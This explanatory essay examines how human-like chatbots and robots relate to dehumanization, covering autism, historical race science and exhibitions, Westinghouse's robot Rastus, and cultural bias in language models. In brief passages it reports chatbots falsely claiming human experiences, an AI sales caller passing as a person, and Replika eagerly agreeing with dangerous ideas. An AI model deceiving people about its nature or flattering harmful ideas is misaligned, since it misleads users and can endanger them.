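# Human-like chatbots and robots, and who counts as human

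## What human-like machines are, and what it means to deny someone's humanity

Human-like AI includes chatbots, robots and avatars that imitate human communication, behavior or appearance. Companies sell them as assistants, tutors and companions. Their makers have to decide what a human is like, including how a person talks, what a face does during a conversation and how much feeling belongs in a reply. Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025), in *I Hadn't Thought About That*, interviewed people who make such systems, and one described text-only communication as "overly robotic." Many autistic people prefer text because it is clearer and puts them under less social pressure. Other people often call autistic people robotic for the way they communicate.

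So people treat the same behavior as a flaw in a chatbot and as a sign that a person lacks something human. The question is whether the judgment about machines influences the judgment about people, and what happens to those people if it does. This question concerns many groups besides autistic people. Scientists and engineers have at various times treated disabled people, racialized groups, women and speakers of non-standard dialects as less than fully human, and anyone who builds a machine to pass for a person has to model it on some people and not others.

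### What makes a machine seem human

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. People do it to animals, rivers and commercial brands, mostly without intending to, and lonely people do it more. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) traces the habit to the fact that people know more about humans than about anything else. When an unfamiliar thing gives off a human-like cue, they use that knowledge to fill in the rest.

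Anthropomorphic design is the set of design choices that lead users to attribute human qualities to a machine. Designers choose some human-like cues, such as a chatbot's name, a warm voice or an icon that suggests typing. Others are unplanned, because language models learn from text written by people, which is full of first-hand accounts of human life. Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues (2024), in *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, collected examples of chatbots claiming to have eaten pizza or to have a child. They prefer "anthropomorphic" to "human-like" because the likeness is something people perceive, and they can perceive it even in a stone. If the likeness depends on the perceiver, so does the standard for judging it, and people's standards differ.

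Replika, a companion chatbot from the company Luka, is a clear example of anthropomorphic design. According to *Missing the human in AI* (Monti, Grünloh and Worthington, 2026), it began with a chatbot that Luka's co-founder Eugenia Kuyda built from the text messages of a friend who had died. Users pick their companion's name, looks and personality, and paying users can turn the default "friend" into a girlfriend, a wife, a sister or a mentor. A classic example among robots is Kismet, a mechanical head with movable eyebrows, ears and lips that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1990s. Nobody would mistake Kismet for a person, but engineers who build androids try to copy human appearance so closely that people can barely tell the difference.

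### The familiar worries

The most common concerns about these machines are about the user, and the simplest is deception. In May 2026, the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* described a Brisbane radio host who took a sales call from "Daniel," an AI voice assistant, and needed several minutes to realize she was not speaking to a person.

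Misplaced trust is harder to identify, since people can feel it even when they know exactly what the machine is. Monti and colleagues each opened a Replika account in September 2023 and kept a journal for about two weeks. All three knew that a language model produces text without intending anything by it, but they still caught themselves looking for an intention. One tried out preposterous and dangerous ideas on the bot, got enthusiastic agreement, and briefly wondered whether the bot was being sarcastic.

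Another concern is emotional dependence. In *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026), the MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle says that people who form a connection with a robot "start to think that it's alive" and that it loves them. Parents have told researchers about children who are convinced that a person is inside the phone. Such attachment can also affect privacy. Akbulut and colleagues argue that users who trust a machine and feel close to it may tell it things they would otherwise keep to themselves. One of the Replika journals describes the early exchanges as closer to "data gathering" than to conversation. The parents' testimony and three researchers' diaries about a 2023 product show that such reactions occur, but not how common they are.

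In all of these cases, the person harmed is the one at the keyboard or on the phone. The "robotic" text message involves a different harm, which can reach people who never use a chatbot. If designers and users settle on one picture of human behavior, people who do not fit it may be judged by it. Cheng and colleagues see this danger even in well-meant attempts to make chatbots less human-like, because sorting language into human and machine-like risks reinforcing harmful ideas about "what—and whose—language is considered more or less human."

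The word "dehumanization" has a different meaning in each discussion. Monti and colleagues use it for what happens to users who give care and attention to something that cannot return them. In the psychology of prejudice it has an older meaning, which applies to people whom others measure against a machine.

### Two ways of seeing someone as less than human

To dehumanize people is to deny them full humanity, either openly or by attributing fewer human qualities to them. The psychologist Nick Haslam complained that most theories of dehumanization had never specified what those qualities are. In *Dehumanization* (2006), he proposed that people have two different ideas of humanness. One covers what separates humans from animals, such as civility, refinement, moral sense and reason. The other, which he calls human nature, covers what people regard as fundamentally typical of humans: warmth,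 emotion, curiosity and individual will. A trait can fit one idea without fitting the other, just as wings are central to being a bird but do not distinguish birds from every other creature. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, an account from Haslam's research group, gives politeness as a trait that people consider unique to humans but not part of human nature, and curiosity as the reverse.

Some evidence supports the distinction. In three studies by Haslam's group, participants rated personality traits on both questions, and the two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively related.

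Each idea of humanness has a corresponding form of dehumanization. In animalistic dehumanization, an observer denies that someone has civility and reason, and sees them as coarse, childlike or driven by instinct. The observer tends to feel disgust or contempt and to regard the person as inferior. In mechanistic dehumanization, the observer denies that someone has warmth, emotion and individuality, and sees them as cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable, like an object or an automaton. The observer usually feels indifferent and regards the person as distant more than inferior. An observer can dehumanize the same person in both ways at once.

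In Haslam's model, people can deny others' humanity without hatred or even conflict. In a test of quick, automatic associations, he and Stephen Loughnan found that participants linked artists with animals and businesspeople with automata, though neither artists nor businesspeople are ordinary targets of prejudice. The model therefore suits technology, where a developer may think a certain way of talking sounds like a machine without wishing anyone harm. It fits less well with the comparison of autistic people to robots, because Haslam put disability on the animalistic side, drawing on the history of comparing people with cognitive disabilities to parasites and animals, and kept the mechanistic side mainly for medicine and technology.

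Infrahumanization is related to the animalistic form of dehumanization but is milder. The term comes from Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues, who found that people see their own group as more human than other groups. People attribute happiness, fear and anger, which animals also have, about equally to everyone, but they more readily attribute nostalgia, embarrassment or admiration to members of their own group. Because embarrassment is not a flattering emotion to attribute, Leyens and colleagues took this to be something other than simple favoritism.

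That reading is now in some doubt. Hui and Kung's *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* (2026) cites a review of 152 infrahumanization studies, 121 of which used "uniquely human" emotions that were also more prosocial than the animal ones, such as guilt and remorse compared with anger. Participants who attributed fewer of those emotions to outsiders may only have been judging them less nice. Hui and Kung balanced their word lists to remove this problem and asked 235 children in Hong Kong, aged 9 to 12, about imaginary classmates who did or did not conform to gender norms. The children attributed human emotions and traits equally to both. Yet in an earlier study by the same researchers, children of the same ages rated nonconforming classmates as more animal-like on a picture scale. Because different measures give different results, the claim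 that a group "is dehumanized" is not very informative unless one knows how the researchers measured it.

### Minds that act and minds that feel

A separate line of research measures how much mind people see in a thing, and it has included a robot from the start. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys for *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, in which people compared thirteen characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a family dog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and the robot Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more.

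The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together, and found that they formed two dimensions. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, and accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the ratings. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, included self-control, memory, morality and thought, and accounted for another 8 percent. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) summarizes the ratings for some of the characters: the robot was rated as having moderate agency and little experience, the dog as having much experience and little agency, and a typical adult as having plenty of both. The number of dimensions is still unsettled, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) lists research that finds one, two or three.

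The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match). The more experience they saw in it, the more painful they thought it would be to harm it (0.85). If the same pattern holds when people judge other humans, seeing someone as robot-like is dangerous because the observer still holds that person responsible but worries less about hurting them.

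In-Mind matches experience to Haslam's human nature, and agency to the qualities that separate people from animals. The match is good but imperfect, because Haslam counts individual will as part of human nature, whereas agency in the mind surveys is mostly self-control and planning.

### Whose social behavior is the standard

Neuronormativity is the habit of treating the social behavior of neurotypical people, in this case people who are not autistic, as the standard for everyone. By this standard, an autistic person who avoids eye contact or speaks in an unusual rhythm lacks social skills. The standard is built into diagnosis. *Vocal smile is recognized but not embodied in autistic adults* notes that a widely used clinical assessment for autism counts atypical intonation as a sign. It also reports that clinicians and researchers describe autistic speech as either monotonous or exaggerated.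 Only monotonous speech resembles that of a movie robot, so the stereotype of autistic people as robotic ignores the exaggerated speech.

Many autistic people respond by masking, which means suppressing their own behavior to meet neuronormative expectations. Isa, a young adult quoted in *Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens*, makes sure to look directly at neurotypical people "for as long as I can." Isa learned only later that other people don't have to manage their gaze this way.

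In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton offered a different account, the "double empathy problem," in which autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other and the trouble does not come only from a deficit on the autistic side. According to the research that *How neurotypical listeners recognize emotions expressed through vocal cues* reviews, autistic speakers often follow different conventions for pitch, loudness and speed, and non-autistic listeners then have difficulty telling what they feel. Rizvi and colleagues point to work by Catherine Crompton and others in which autistic people had high rapport with one another. This counts against a one-sided deficit, which should make interactions between two autistic people go worst of all. It does not settle the matter, because people can have rapport without understanding each other accurately.

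The two accounts have different implications for chatbot design. If there is only one competent way of communicating, a human-like machine should copy it, but if there are several, the designer is choosing which one to copy and call human.

Elderkin and Todd (2026), in *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations*, tested indirectly whether people picture autistic adults as machine-like. They showed 527 non-autistic students 400 pairs of blurry faces each and had them pick the face that looked more like an autistic man, an autistic woman, or a neurotypical man or woman. Averaging each student's choices gave a portrait of what that student had in mind. Other students, who did not know whom the portraits depicted, rated them on a scale from 0 (machine-like) to 100 (human). Portraits of autistic men averaged 61, against 68 for neurotypical men, and for women the figures were 59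 and 67. The portraits of autistic people also came out as more animal-like, by a wider margin than they did as machine-like.

When the students who had made the portraits openly rated how machine-like the groups were, their ratings of autistic and neurotypical people did not differ overall, though they rated autistic women as somewhat more machine-like than neurotypical women. A student's open rating also did not predict how machine-like that student's portrait would look. All the participants were undergraduates at one Californian university, and the base faces were white. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that people can picture a group as machine-like while denying that they see it that way.

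### From a design choice to a harm

No chatbot played any part in that experiment. The students brought the association with them. Anyone who thinks that human-like AI makes matters worse therefore needs an account of how, and the suspected route has four steps:

1. Designers choose a template of the human, such as warm, spoken, expressive conversation.
2. Designers and users mark behavior outside the template as machine-like.
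3. People who deal with these machines come to see humans who behave that way as less human.
4. Employers, teachers, customers or automated systems test those humans, or treat them, accordingly.

Each step needs its own evidence, because any of them could be false even if the others are true. Interviews like those by Rizvi and colleagues can show which template developers have in mind and what they call robotic, but not whether anyone's view of autistic people has changed. The researchers rely on studies of media portrayals and of contact between social groups for that link. A direct test would have to compare how people judge others with and without exposure to a particular design.

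Bad treatment can also arise without a template. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI*, which quotes a Bloomberg story from June 2025, describes Jessica Lindsey, a call center agent whose customers shout at her to put them through to a real human. They have just struggled through an automated phone menu, and she is reading from a script the client approved. The menu and the script are enough to explain why customers mistake her for AI, regardless of what chatbot designers think a human sounds like.

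## How science and engineering have ranked people as more or less human

Long before chatbots, scientists in Europe and the United States chose a template of the human and ranked people by how far they seemed to fall short of it. Showmen and engineers did something related with machines. One showman claimed that an enslaved woman was an automaton, and a century later a company dressed a robot as a slave. These old cases are useful because we can trace them from a measurement or a design, to what people concluded from it, to what they then did to someone.

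### Faces and skulls

The Dutch anatomist Petrus Camper (1722–1789) compared heads by drawing two straight lines on a profile. *On the Mensuration of the Human Skull* describes one line from the opening of the ear to the base of the nose, and another from the most prominent part of the forehead to the furthest point of the upper jaw. The angle between them, called the facial angle, is larger in an upright face than in one with a projecting jaw. Camper thought the angle distinguished animal species from each other, and human nations too. The journal Glass Bead reproduces a 1791 engraving of his scheme that runs from a monkey to the god Apollo.

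According to *Evolution as a Solution*, Camper was looking for ideal beauty. He found it only in classical sculpture, and thought white men came closest among living people. His facial angles for Black people nearly matched those for certain apes, but he meant this as a comparison of geometry and aesthetics. He stressed the anatomical differences between apes and humans, held that all humans share one origin, and opposed slavery. Later writers nevertheless connected the angle to intellect and morals. It could not have measured either because, as *On the Mensuration of the Human Skull* explains, the jaw and the sinuses behind the brow set the slope of the line, so the angle gives no information about the size or shape of the braincase.

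Samuel George Morton (1799–1851), a Philadelphia physician, collected about a thousand skulls and estimated brain size by measuring how much white pepper seed they held. He averaged the results for each of the five races in the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach's classification. *The fault in his seeds* (Mitchell, 2018) describes how Morton used these averages to rank the races by intelligence, with white Anglo-Saxons at the top, and argued that the races had separate origins and differed from each other as species do. This gave a scientific justification to slavery and to American expansion across the continent. The averages he published in 1839 rested on 147 Native American skulls but only 29 African and 10 "Mongolian" ones.

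Scholars have argued for decades about whether Morton also skewed the measurements. He had replaced the seed with lead shot, which gave steadier results. In 1978 the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould calculated that this change raised the African average by 5.4 cubic inches and the Caucasian average by only 1.8. Seed packs down, and Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously stuffed more of it into the white skulls. Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, disputed this after remeasuring about half the collection and finding the shot figures mostly accurate. But Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, pointed out that Gould had also assumed the shot figures were accurate, so remeasuring the skulls could not refute him.

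Mitchell then found some of the missing seed measurements, handwritten by Morton in his personal copy of his catalogue. Among skulls that Morton had measured both ways, the average measurement rose by 1.9 cubic inches for African skulls and 3.4 for Caucasian ones, the reverse of the pattern Gould had inferred. The comparison includes only five African skulls, so Gould could still be right, but for now there is no good evidence that he was. Much of the gap he found probably came from skulls that Morton borrowed in 1839 and never remeasured.

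The more important comparison is with Friedrich Tiedemann, a German anatomist of the same period who independently produced similar data and used them to argue for racial equality and the abolition of slavery. Morton may therefore have measured honestly and still produced a racist ranking. His prejudice entered when he interpreted the numbers, so checking only the accuracy of his measurements would not have revealed it. It is easy to find in his prose, which describes the English as having "indomitable courage" and the Irish of the southwest as having a "wild look and manner."

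Such rankings extended beyond race. In 1848, Carl Gustav Carus published a treatise arguing that the races had unequal capacity for intellectual development. He treated the skull as the best guide to a person's intellect. *Romantic racism* cites the historian Michael Hagner's observation that Carus's racial theory overlapped with disdain for women and disabled people.

### The monkey house and the mental age

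In September 1906 the Bronx Zoo exhibited a Congolese man, Ota Benga, in its monkey house with an orangutan. Samuel Verner, an American businessman and explorer, had first brought him to the United States for the 1904 World's Fair in St. Louis, which also exhibited him. Black Baptist ministers in New York protested that he was a human being with a soul, and the zoo ended the display before the end of the month. Ota Benga then lived in a Brooklyn orphanage, later worked in Virginia, and killed himself in 1916.

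By putting Ota Benga in a cage with an ape, the zoo invited visitors to compare the two themselves, in front of him and without measuring anything. The exhibit was also directly connected to eugenics, the program of improving a population by controlling who has children. Madison Grant, the secretary of the society that ran the zoo, became one of the best-known American eugenicists and published a book about the supposed decline of the "Nordic" race in the year Ota Benga died.

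Eugenicists found intelligence tests more useful than skull measurements. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised their test in Paris in 1905 to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help, and Binet warned against treating a child's score as fixed. Henry Goddard, a psychologist at a New Jersey institution for people whom doctors then called "feeble-minded," brought the test to the United States and treated low scores as a sign of an inherited defect. In 1910 he proposed the word "moron" for adults with a mental age of eight to twelve.

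Carrie Buck, a young woman in a Virginia institution, tested at a mental age of nine. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled in *Buck v. Bell* that the state could sterilize her, and it did. Over the twentieth century American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Binet, like Camper, built an instrument for a limited purpose and could not control what other people decided it measured.

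### An enslaved woman passed off as a machine

In August 1835, P. T. Barnum paid $1,000 for the right to possess and exhibit Joice Heth, an old, blind, enslaved Black woman who could move only one arm, for ten months. He advertised her as 161 years old and as George Washington's former nurse. In *P.T. Barnum on Joice Heth, 1855*, an excerpt from his autobiography, he recalled that the New York show brought in about $1,500 a week.

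In Boston, Heth appeared in the same building as the Turk, a chess-playing figure in a turban that seemed to run on clockwork but concealed a human player. When attendance fell, a newspaper printed a letter signed "A Visitor." Its writer claimed that Heth was "not a human being" but an automaton made of whalebone, rubber and springs, and that the exhibitor supplied her voice by ventriloquism. Barnum's autobiography doesn't name the writer, but The Lost Museum Archive's *The Joice Heth Exhibit* identifies him as Barnum. After the letter appeared, people who had stayed away wanted to see the machine, and earlier visitors came back to check whether Heth was human.

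Barnum also told of an elderly woman who felt Heth's pulse and announced that Heth was alive after all. His assistant, Levi Lyman, explained that the pulse worked on the same principle as the pendulum of a clock. The woman then told her son, "this thing is not alive at all." She believed Lyman's explanation even though Heth had a heartbeat, sang hymns and answered questions. Barnum told the story as a joke and made his living by deceiving people, so the details may be invented.

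In *George Washington's “Mammy”*, Louis Chude-Sokei argues that Americans were already prepared to believe that a living Black woman was a device. American law and custom treated an enslaved person as a thing, somewhere between animal and human, and people often described slaves as automatons because they thought of them as mindless labor. He finds it stunning that the audience accepted the story so easily. The evidence that they accepted it is weaker than he suggests, since by Barnum's account many came back because they were unsure. A safer conclusion is that a newspaper could print the claim and that uncertainty about it sold tickets.

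Reporters meanwhile compared Heth to an animal. The *New York Sun* likened her fingers to the claws of a bird of prey, so she underwent both of Haslam's forms of dehumanization in the same season. Mount Vernon's *Joice Heth* describes a *New York Herald* report of a conversation that also set her apart by her speech, giving the visitor's words in perfect English and her answers in dialect spelling.

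Abolitionists denounced the exhibition while it was running, but Barnum kept profiting from Heth after she died in February 1836. About 1,500 people paid fifty cents each to watch a surgeon dissect her body, and he concluded that she had been eighty at most. According to the Lost Museum Archive, many white Americans objected to the dissection of "respectable" people, so anatomists mostly used the bodies of paupers, criminals and Black people.

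### The robot as a slave

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. His brother Josef suggested the word, from *robota*, the forced labor that serfs owed their lord. The robots in the play are workers made of artificial flesh. A factory sells them as cheap labor without feelings or needs, and they eventually revolt and wipe out humanity. *Prognosticating Echoes* (Chude-Sokei, 2017) quotes the critic Evan Eisenberg, who took the robot as an image of what men become after years on an assembly line. Eisenberg traced the word to a Russian root for "work", which leaves out the Czech word's meaning of forced labor.

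Chude-Sokei objects that Eisenberg's reading leaves out race. The United States was still reeling from racial violence when the play arrived, and white Southerners had long told stories about slaves who burn the plantation. An uprising of manufactured workers would have reminded Americans of slave revolts as well as strikes. Chude-Sokei also argues that Čapek himself wrote race into the play, along with its other meanings. His argument is more convincing about the audience than about the word "robot", because Czech serfdom was not racial slavery. He points to Helena's discovery in the play that resistance is one of the defining qualities of a soul. By that standard, a perfectly obedient worker cannot prove they are a person.

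Abnet (2020), in *The American Robot*, finds that from the late 1920s Americans used "robot" less for workers whom industry had turned into machines and more for human-like machines that replaced workers. Much of the change came from Westinghouse, an electrical company. It built six mechanical men and women between 1927 and 1939 and sent them around the United States and Canada to calm public fears about machinery.

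One of the six was Rastus, which Westinghouse's engineers built in 1930. They molded black rubber into a caricature of a Black man, dressed it in overalls, and named it after a character from minstrel shows, in which white performers blackened their faces to mock Black people. On stage, the engineer Phillips Thomas re-enacted the legend of William Tell, who shot an apple off his son's head. Thomas aimed a bow at an apple on the robot's head and fired a beam of light into a sensor in its eyes, which triggered a fuse that knocked the apple off. Rastus also bowed and mumbled a few words at the press of a button, and Thomas usually had it sweep the floor.

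The racial meaning was explicit. The *Chicago Daily Tribune* reported the event under a headline about "New Slaves," meaning electrons, and explained that they had an advantage over all other creations because they were "all exactly alike" and dependable. Interchangeability is a central feature of mechanistic dehumanization, and the newspaper presented it as the ideal quality in a worker. Abnet points out that Westinghouse's other robots had more personality. They smoked cigarettes, and some told jokes, while Rastus was the object of the joke. Abnet adds that Westinghouse could not make audiences accept its message.

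Chude-Sokei argues that Westinghouse gave its machine the form of a Black person to make an alien technology feel familiar and controllable. He sees the same tactic in the early record business. Many people found a voice without a body terrifying, so companies sold them voices they knew from the minstrel stage. One of the biggest sellers was Bert Williams, a Black performer who appeared in blackface. If Chude-Sokei is right, Westinghouse drew on racism in designing the machine, building it to fit the picture of a harmless servant that white customers already had.

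### Wynter's argument about "Man"

In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003), the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter tries to explain why one ranking of people has followed another for five centuries. Her central claim is that Europeans developed a local idea of what a person is, which she calls "Man," and then treated it "as if it were the human itself," much as a speaker might believe that everyone else has an accent. People who make this mistake about humanity see other ways of living as lacking something rather than as alternatives.

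Wynter tells the history in stages. In medieval Europe the standard person was a Christian, sinful by nature and in need of the Church. Renaissance thinkers replaced him with what Wynter calls Man1, a rational being who governs himself and obeys the laws of the state. Man1 appeared as Europeans were conquering the peoples of the Americas and enslaving Africans, and both groups became his opposite, humans who supposedly lacked reason. From the late eighteenth century Man2 took over, a biological and economic being whom evolution has favored and whose success in life seems to prove it. His opposites are the colonized, above all Black people, and also the poor and the jobless. Eugenics fits this stage because it ranks people by supposed genetic merit.

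Her main example is a sixteenth-century dispute over Spain's treatment of the people it had conquered. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar, wrote that they were as inferior to Spaniards as children to adults or women to men, and "almost as monkeys are to men." The priest Bartolomé de Las Casas replied that even human sacrifice was an error that arose from natural reason, so it did not prove that they lacked reason. Las Casas was inconsistent, having earlier recommended importing enslaved Africans to spare the Indians, which he came to regret.

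Much of this history is easy to check. Sepúlveda did write those words, and Europeans did justify conquest and slavery by claiming that their victims lacked reason. The division into stages is also a historical claim, but a less certain one. Morton ranked races biologically, as Man2 should, but according to Mitchell he believed that God had made the divisions between them, and the rise of evolutionary thought made him obsolete. Tiedemann worked from the same kind of skulls and reached the opposite conclusion about slavery. So ranking races biologically did not depend on evolutionary thought, and measuring skulls did not force anyone to rank them.

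Other parts of Wynter's argument are philosophical, and historical evidence can't settle them. She holds that every society lives by some description of the human, and that its scholars produce, in a lawlike way, the knowledge that maintains that description. A reader can accept her history without accepting this law. She also holds that present-day struggles over race, class, gender, sexuality and even the climate are all part of a single struggle between Man and the human species as a whole.

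If scholars always end up serving the reigning idea of the human, it is hard to see how Wynter, who counts herself among them, could have stepped outside it. She answers that people have escaped this kind of constraint before. Astronomers once had to describe the heavens in a way that supported the social order, and eventually they no longer had to. She thinks the anticolonial and social movements of the 1950s and 1960s briefly made a similar escape possible for knowledge about human beings.

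Even apart from the law, her central idea explains how people can sincerely believe in universal humanity and still rank others. They mistake their own way of being human for the universal one. In the same way, neuronormativity leads people to see a different way of communicating as a lack of social skills.

### What would show a link to the present

In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) comes close to drawing a direct line from Morton's skull measurements to software that analyzes faces. She writes that physiognomy, the old pseudoscience of reading character from appearance, has come back with computers as "a veneer of objectivity." Her examples are systems whose makers claim to predict criminality, sexual orientation or employability from photos, videos or voice recordings.

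People use both physiognomy and the new systems to infer a hidden trait from a visible one that may have nothing to do with it. But two practices can share a logic, and even a vocabulary, without one having come from the other. Bender points out that a developer can always build a system that takes one kind of data and returns the desired kind of answer, whether or not the data contain the answer. A developer with labeled photographs could therefore reinvent physiognomy without having heard of Camper.

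Establishing descent requires evidence that particular people, books, data or institutions passed the idea on, and that the later practice would have looked different without them. For the older cases, there is often evidence that the idea was passed on. Morton used Blumenbach's races, and the phrenologist George Combe, who believed that the shape of the skull revealed character, lent Morton skulls and wrote an appendix to his 1839 book. Barnum acknowledged that the chess-playing Turk had prepared the public to believe in a mechanical Heth. Westinghouse took the name and costume of its robot Rastus from the minstrel stage. Rastus meets the second requirement too, since it is hard to imagine the robot without minstrel shows.

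Little evidence connects Rastus to chatbots. In his essay for Glass Bead, Chude-Sokei argues that race, sex, labor and immigration still form "the primary template for understanding robots." His best evidence comes from David Levy, an AI expert who wrote a 2007 book on love and sex with robots. Levy compared the coming of lifelike robots to mass immigration from an unknown country, and in a 2016 lecture he used the history of interracial marriage to argue that people should be able to marry robots. These examples show how one advocate used the history of race to explain what a robot is, but they don't show why a design team gave an assistant a particular voice or face.

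Design records, the sources of training data, or interviews with developers could show where developers' ideas of a normal person came from. The developer who told Rizvi and colleagues that text-only communication was "overly robotic" was plainly relying on an idea of how a normal person communicates, but the remark doesn't show where that idea came from. Similar evidence would be needed to trace the origins of the whiteness of many present-day machines and of claims in autism research that autistic people lack something essentially human.

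However, a system can be harmful even if Morton did not influence the people who built it. If an employer uses software to rank applicants from their faces by a trait that faces cannot reveal, measuring the faces more accurately will not help.

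## How developers decide which behavior counts as human

Assumptions about how people normally behave can influence a human-like machine at four points in its development. Designers rely on them when they choose a manner of speaking or a face. The training text reflects the habits of the people who wrote it. Raters add their preferences when they mark one reply as better than another, and evaluators need some standard of success for the finished system. A team could do all of this without anyone saying what they think a human is.

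### The design brief

Rizvi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed sixteen researchers, designers and engineers in the United States who had worked on robots, chatbots, video games and assistive technologies. Each participant completed two surveys and two interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. The first interview was about a recent project, and the second presented workplace scenes in which colleagues behave or communicate in unexpected ways. The recruitment notices left out the phrase "human-like" so that it would not influence who volunteered.

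From the interviews the researchers drew up a list of traits that participants had built in to make their systems seem more human.

| Trait | Participants (of 16) | What it meant in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 10 | Talks like a relative, friend or peer |
| Natural language | 7 | Free-flowing conversation, delayed replies |
| Serious | 6 | Professional, no jokes, not too positive |
| Simple | 6 | No unnecessary features |
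| Helpful | 5 | Clarifies, keeps to the task, saves time |
| Encouraging | 3 | Perky, gives rewards |
| Compassionate | 3 | Friendly, sympathetic |
| Therapeutic | 3 | Calming, like a warm nurse |
| Emotive | 2 | Shows feeling through voice and face |
| Teaches | 2 | Offers casual lessons, some on sensitive topics |
| Ethical | 2 | Safe and private |

The list is less uniform than one might expect. Six participants wanted a serious machine, three wanted an encouraging one, and only two had theirs express emotion through voice or face. Most software is meant to be simple and helpful, so those traits reveal little about how developers see human beings. The delayed reply reveals more, because a machine that could answer at once is made to wait so that it seems like a person.

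The participants revealed more about their picture of a human through what they tried to avoid. The most common fault they reported was that a system seemed "uncanny." One thought certain movements and tiny facial expressions looked "off." Another replaced a numerical scale with words because numbers felt "unnatural." A third believed a repetitive chatbot struck users as "boring" and "robotic," and also remarked on text being "overly robotic." Others worried about monotonous advice, or about a bot that sounded like a child.

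Rizvi and colleagues see parallels with stereotypes of autistic people, who are also often treated like children. One participant thought that humans, unlike robots, can infer someone's inner state from subtle cues, an ability that autistic people are often accused of lacking. These parallels are real, but participants also complained of slow responses and wrong answers, which annoy users of any software and have no particular connection with autism. The equation of text with robots, which matters most to the argument, comes from a single interview.

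Some participants borrowed ideas from other products. One team imitated ChatGPT's interface, and another participant took inspiration from the bird in the language app Duolingo, whose facial expression changes with how much the user practices. Templates can evidently spread between products this way. When the interviewers asked what users or later researchers might conclude about human interaction from their work, most participants had little to say. In their discussion, Rizvi and colleagues write that 12 of the 16 believed their work would have no effect on how people view communication, but in their results they write that 12 did not discuss such effects. The difference matters because someone who has never considered a risk may be more willing to take it seriously than someone who has already rejected it. The study's title is a participant's remark that they hadn't thought about it, which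 better fits the account in the results.

Twelve participants had also not considered the needs of neurodivergent users, such as people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. One left humor out of a bot, assuming these users might misread it. Another proposed "extra persuasive intervention tools" for people the participant thought lacked motivation. Several participants who worked on machine learning thought accessibility was someone else's job. But one who had designed for neurodivergent people remembered how much they appreciated it.

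The researchers also classified each participant as accepting or unaccepting of neurodivergent behavior, and as aware or unaware of it. In one scene, a colleague wears headphones at a research conference, even while presenting. A participant who called this weird, but had no objection after hearing that the colleague was avoiding sensory overload, counted as unaccepting but aware. That is a harsh way to classify a first reaction to something unusual. Four researchers did the coding after writing down their own biases, and two specialists in neurodiversity checked it. An autistic researcher led the team, which may have helped it notice prejudice that others would miss, but a check by like-minded colleagues does not test assumptions they all share.

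Interviews with sixteen volunteers, eleven of them with doctorates, can show that some makers of human-like AI hold such views, but not how common the views are. The researchers relied on what participants said about their own work and did not examine the systems themselves. They also did not interview a comparison group, such as people who build spreadsheets or people outside technology. People who have never built a chatbot might also find text robotic, in which case the makers are only repeating a common view.

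### The training text

Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it from the internet, so people who write a lot online influence the model more than people who don't. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) noted that people outside rich Western countries are less likely to be literate or to use the internet, and that their writing is harder for AI companies to obtain. English also dominates language technology. Atari and colleagues asked which humans researchers meant when they announced that a model had reached "human" performance.

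"Which Humans?" compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT to World Values Survey questions with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT answered each question 1,000 times. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the more distant a nation was, the less GPT's answers resembled its people's, with a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. GPT's answers leaned toward those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which psychologists call WEIRD. On some dimensions, though, its answers fell outside the human range, so it did not imitate Americans well even though its answers were close to theirs overall.

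GPT was also given two tasks that didn't ask for opinions. One was to say which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. GPT's choices resembled those of Dutch, Finnish, Swedish and Irish people. The other task was to list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…" GPT mostly gave personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, whereas people in many other societies would name family ties and social roles. This finding bears most directly on the template, because GPT described a Western person when asked about an average one.

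That model is long obsolete, but newer models still lean the same way. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models were closer to public opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), researchers told models to answer as a "typical person," and the answers fell in the Catholic European part of a widely used map of the world's values. They also clustered much more tightly than real people's answers do. Presenting a European as the typical person is much the same substitution that Wynter criticized, though a model holds no belief about the matter.

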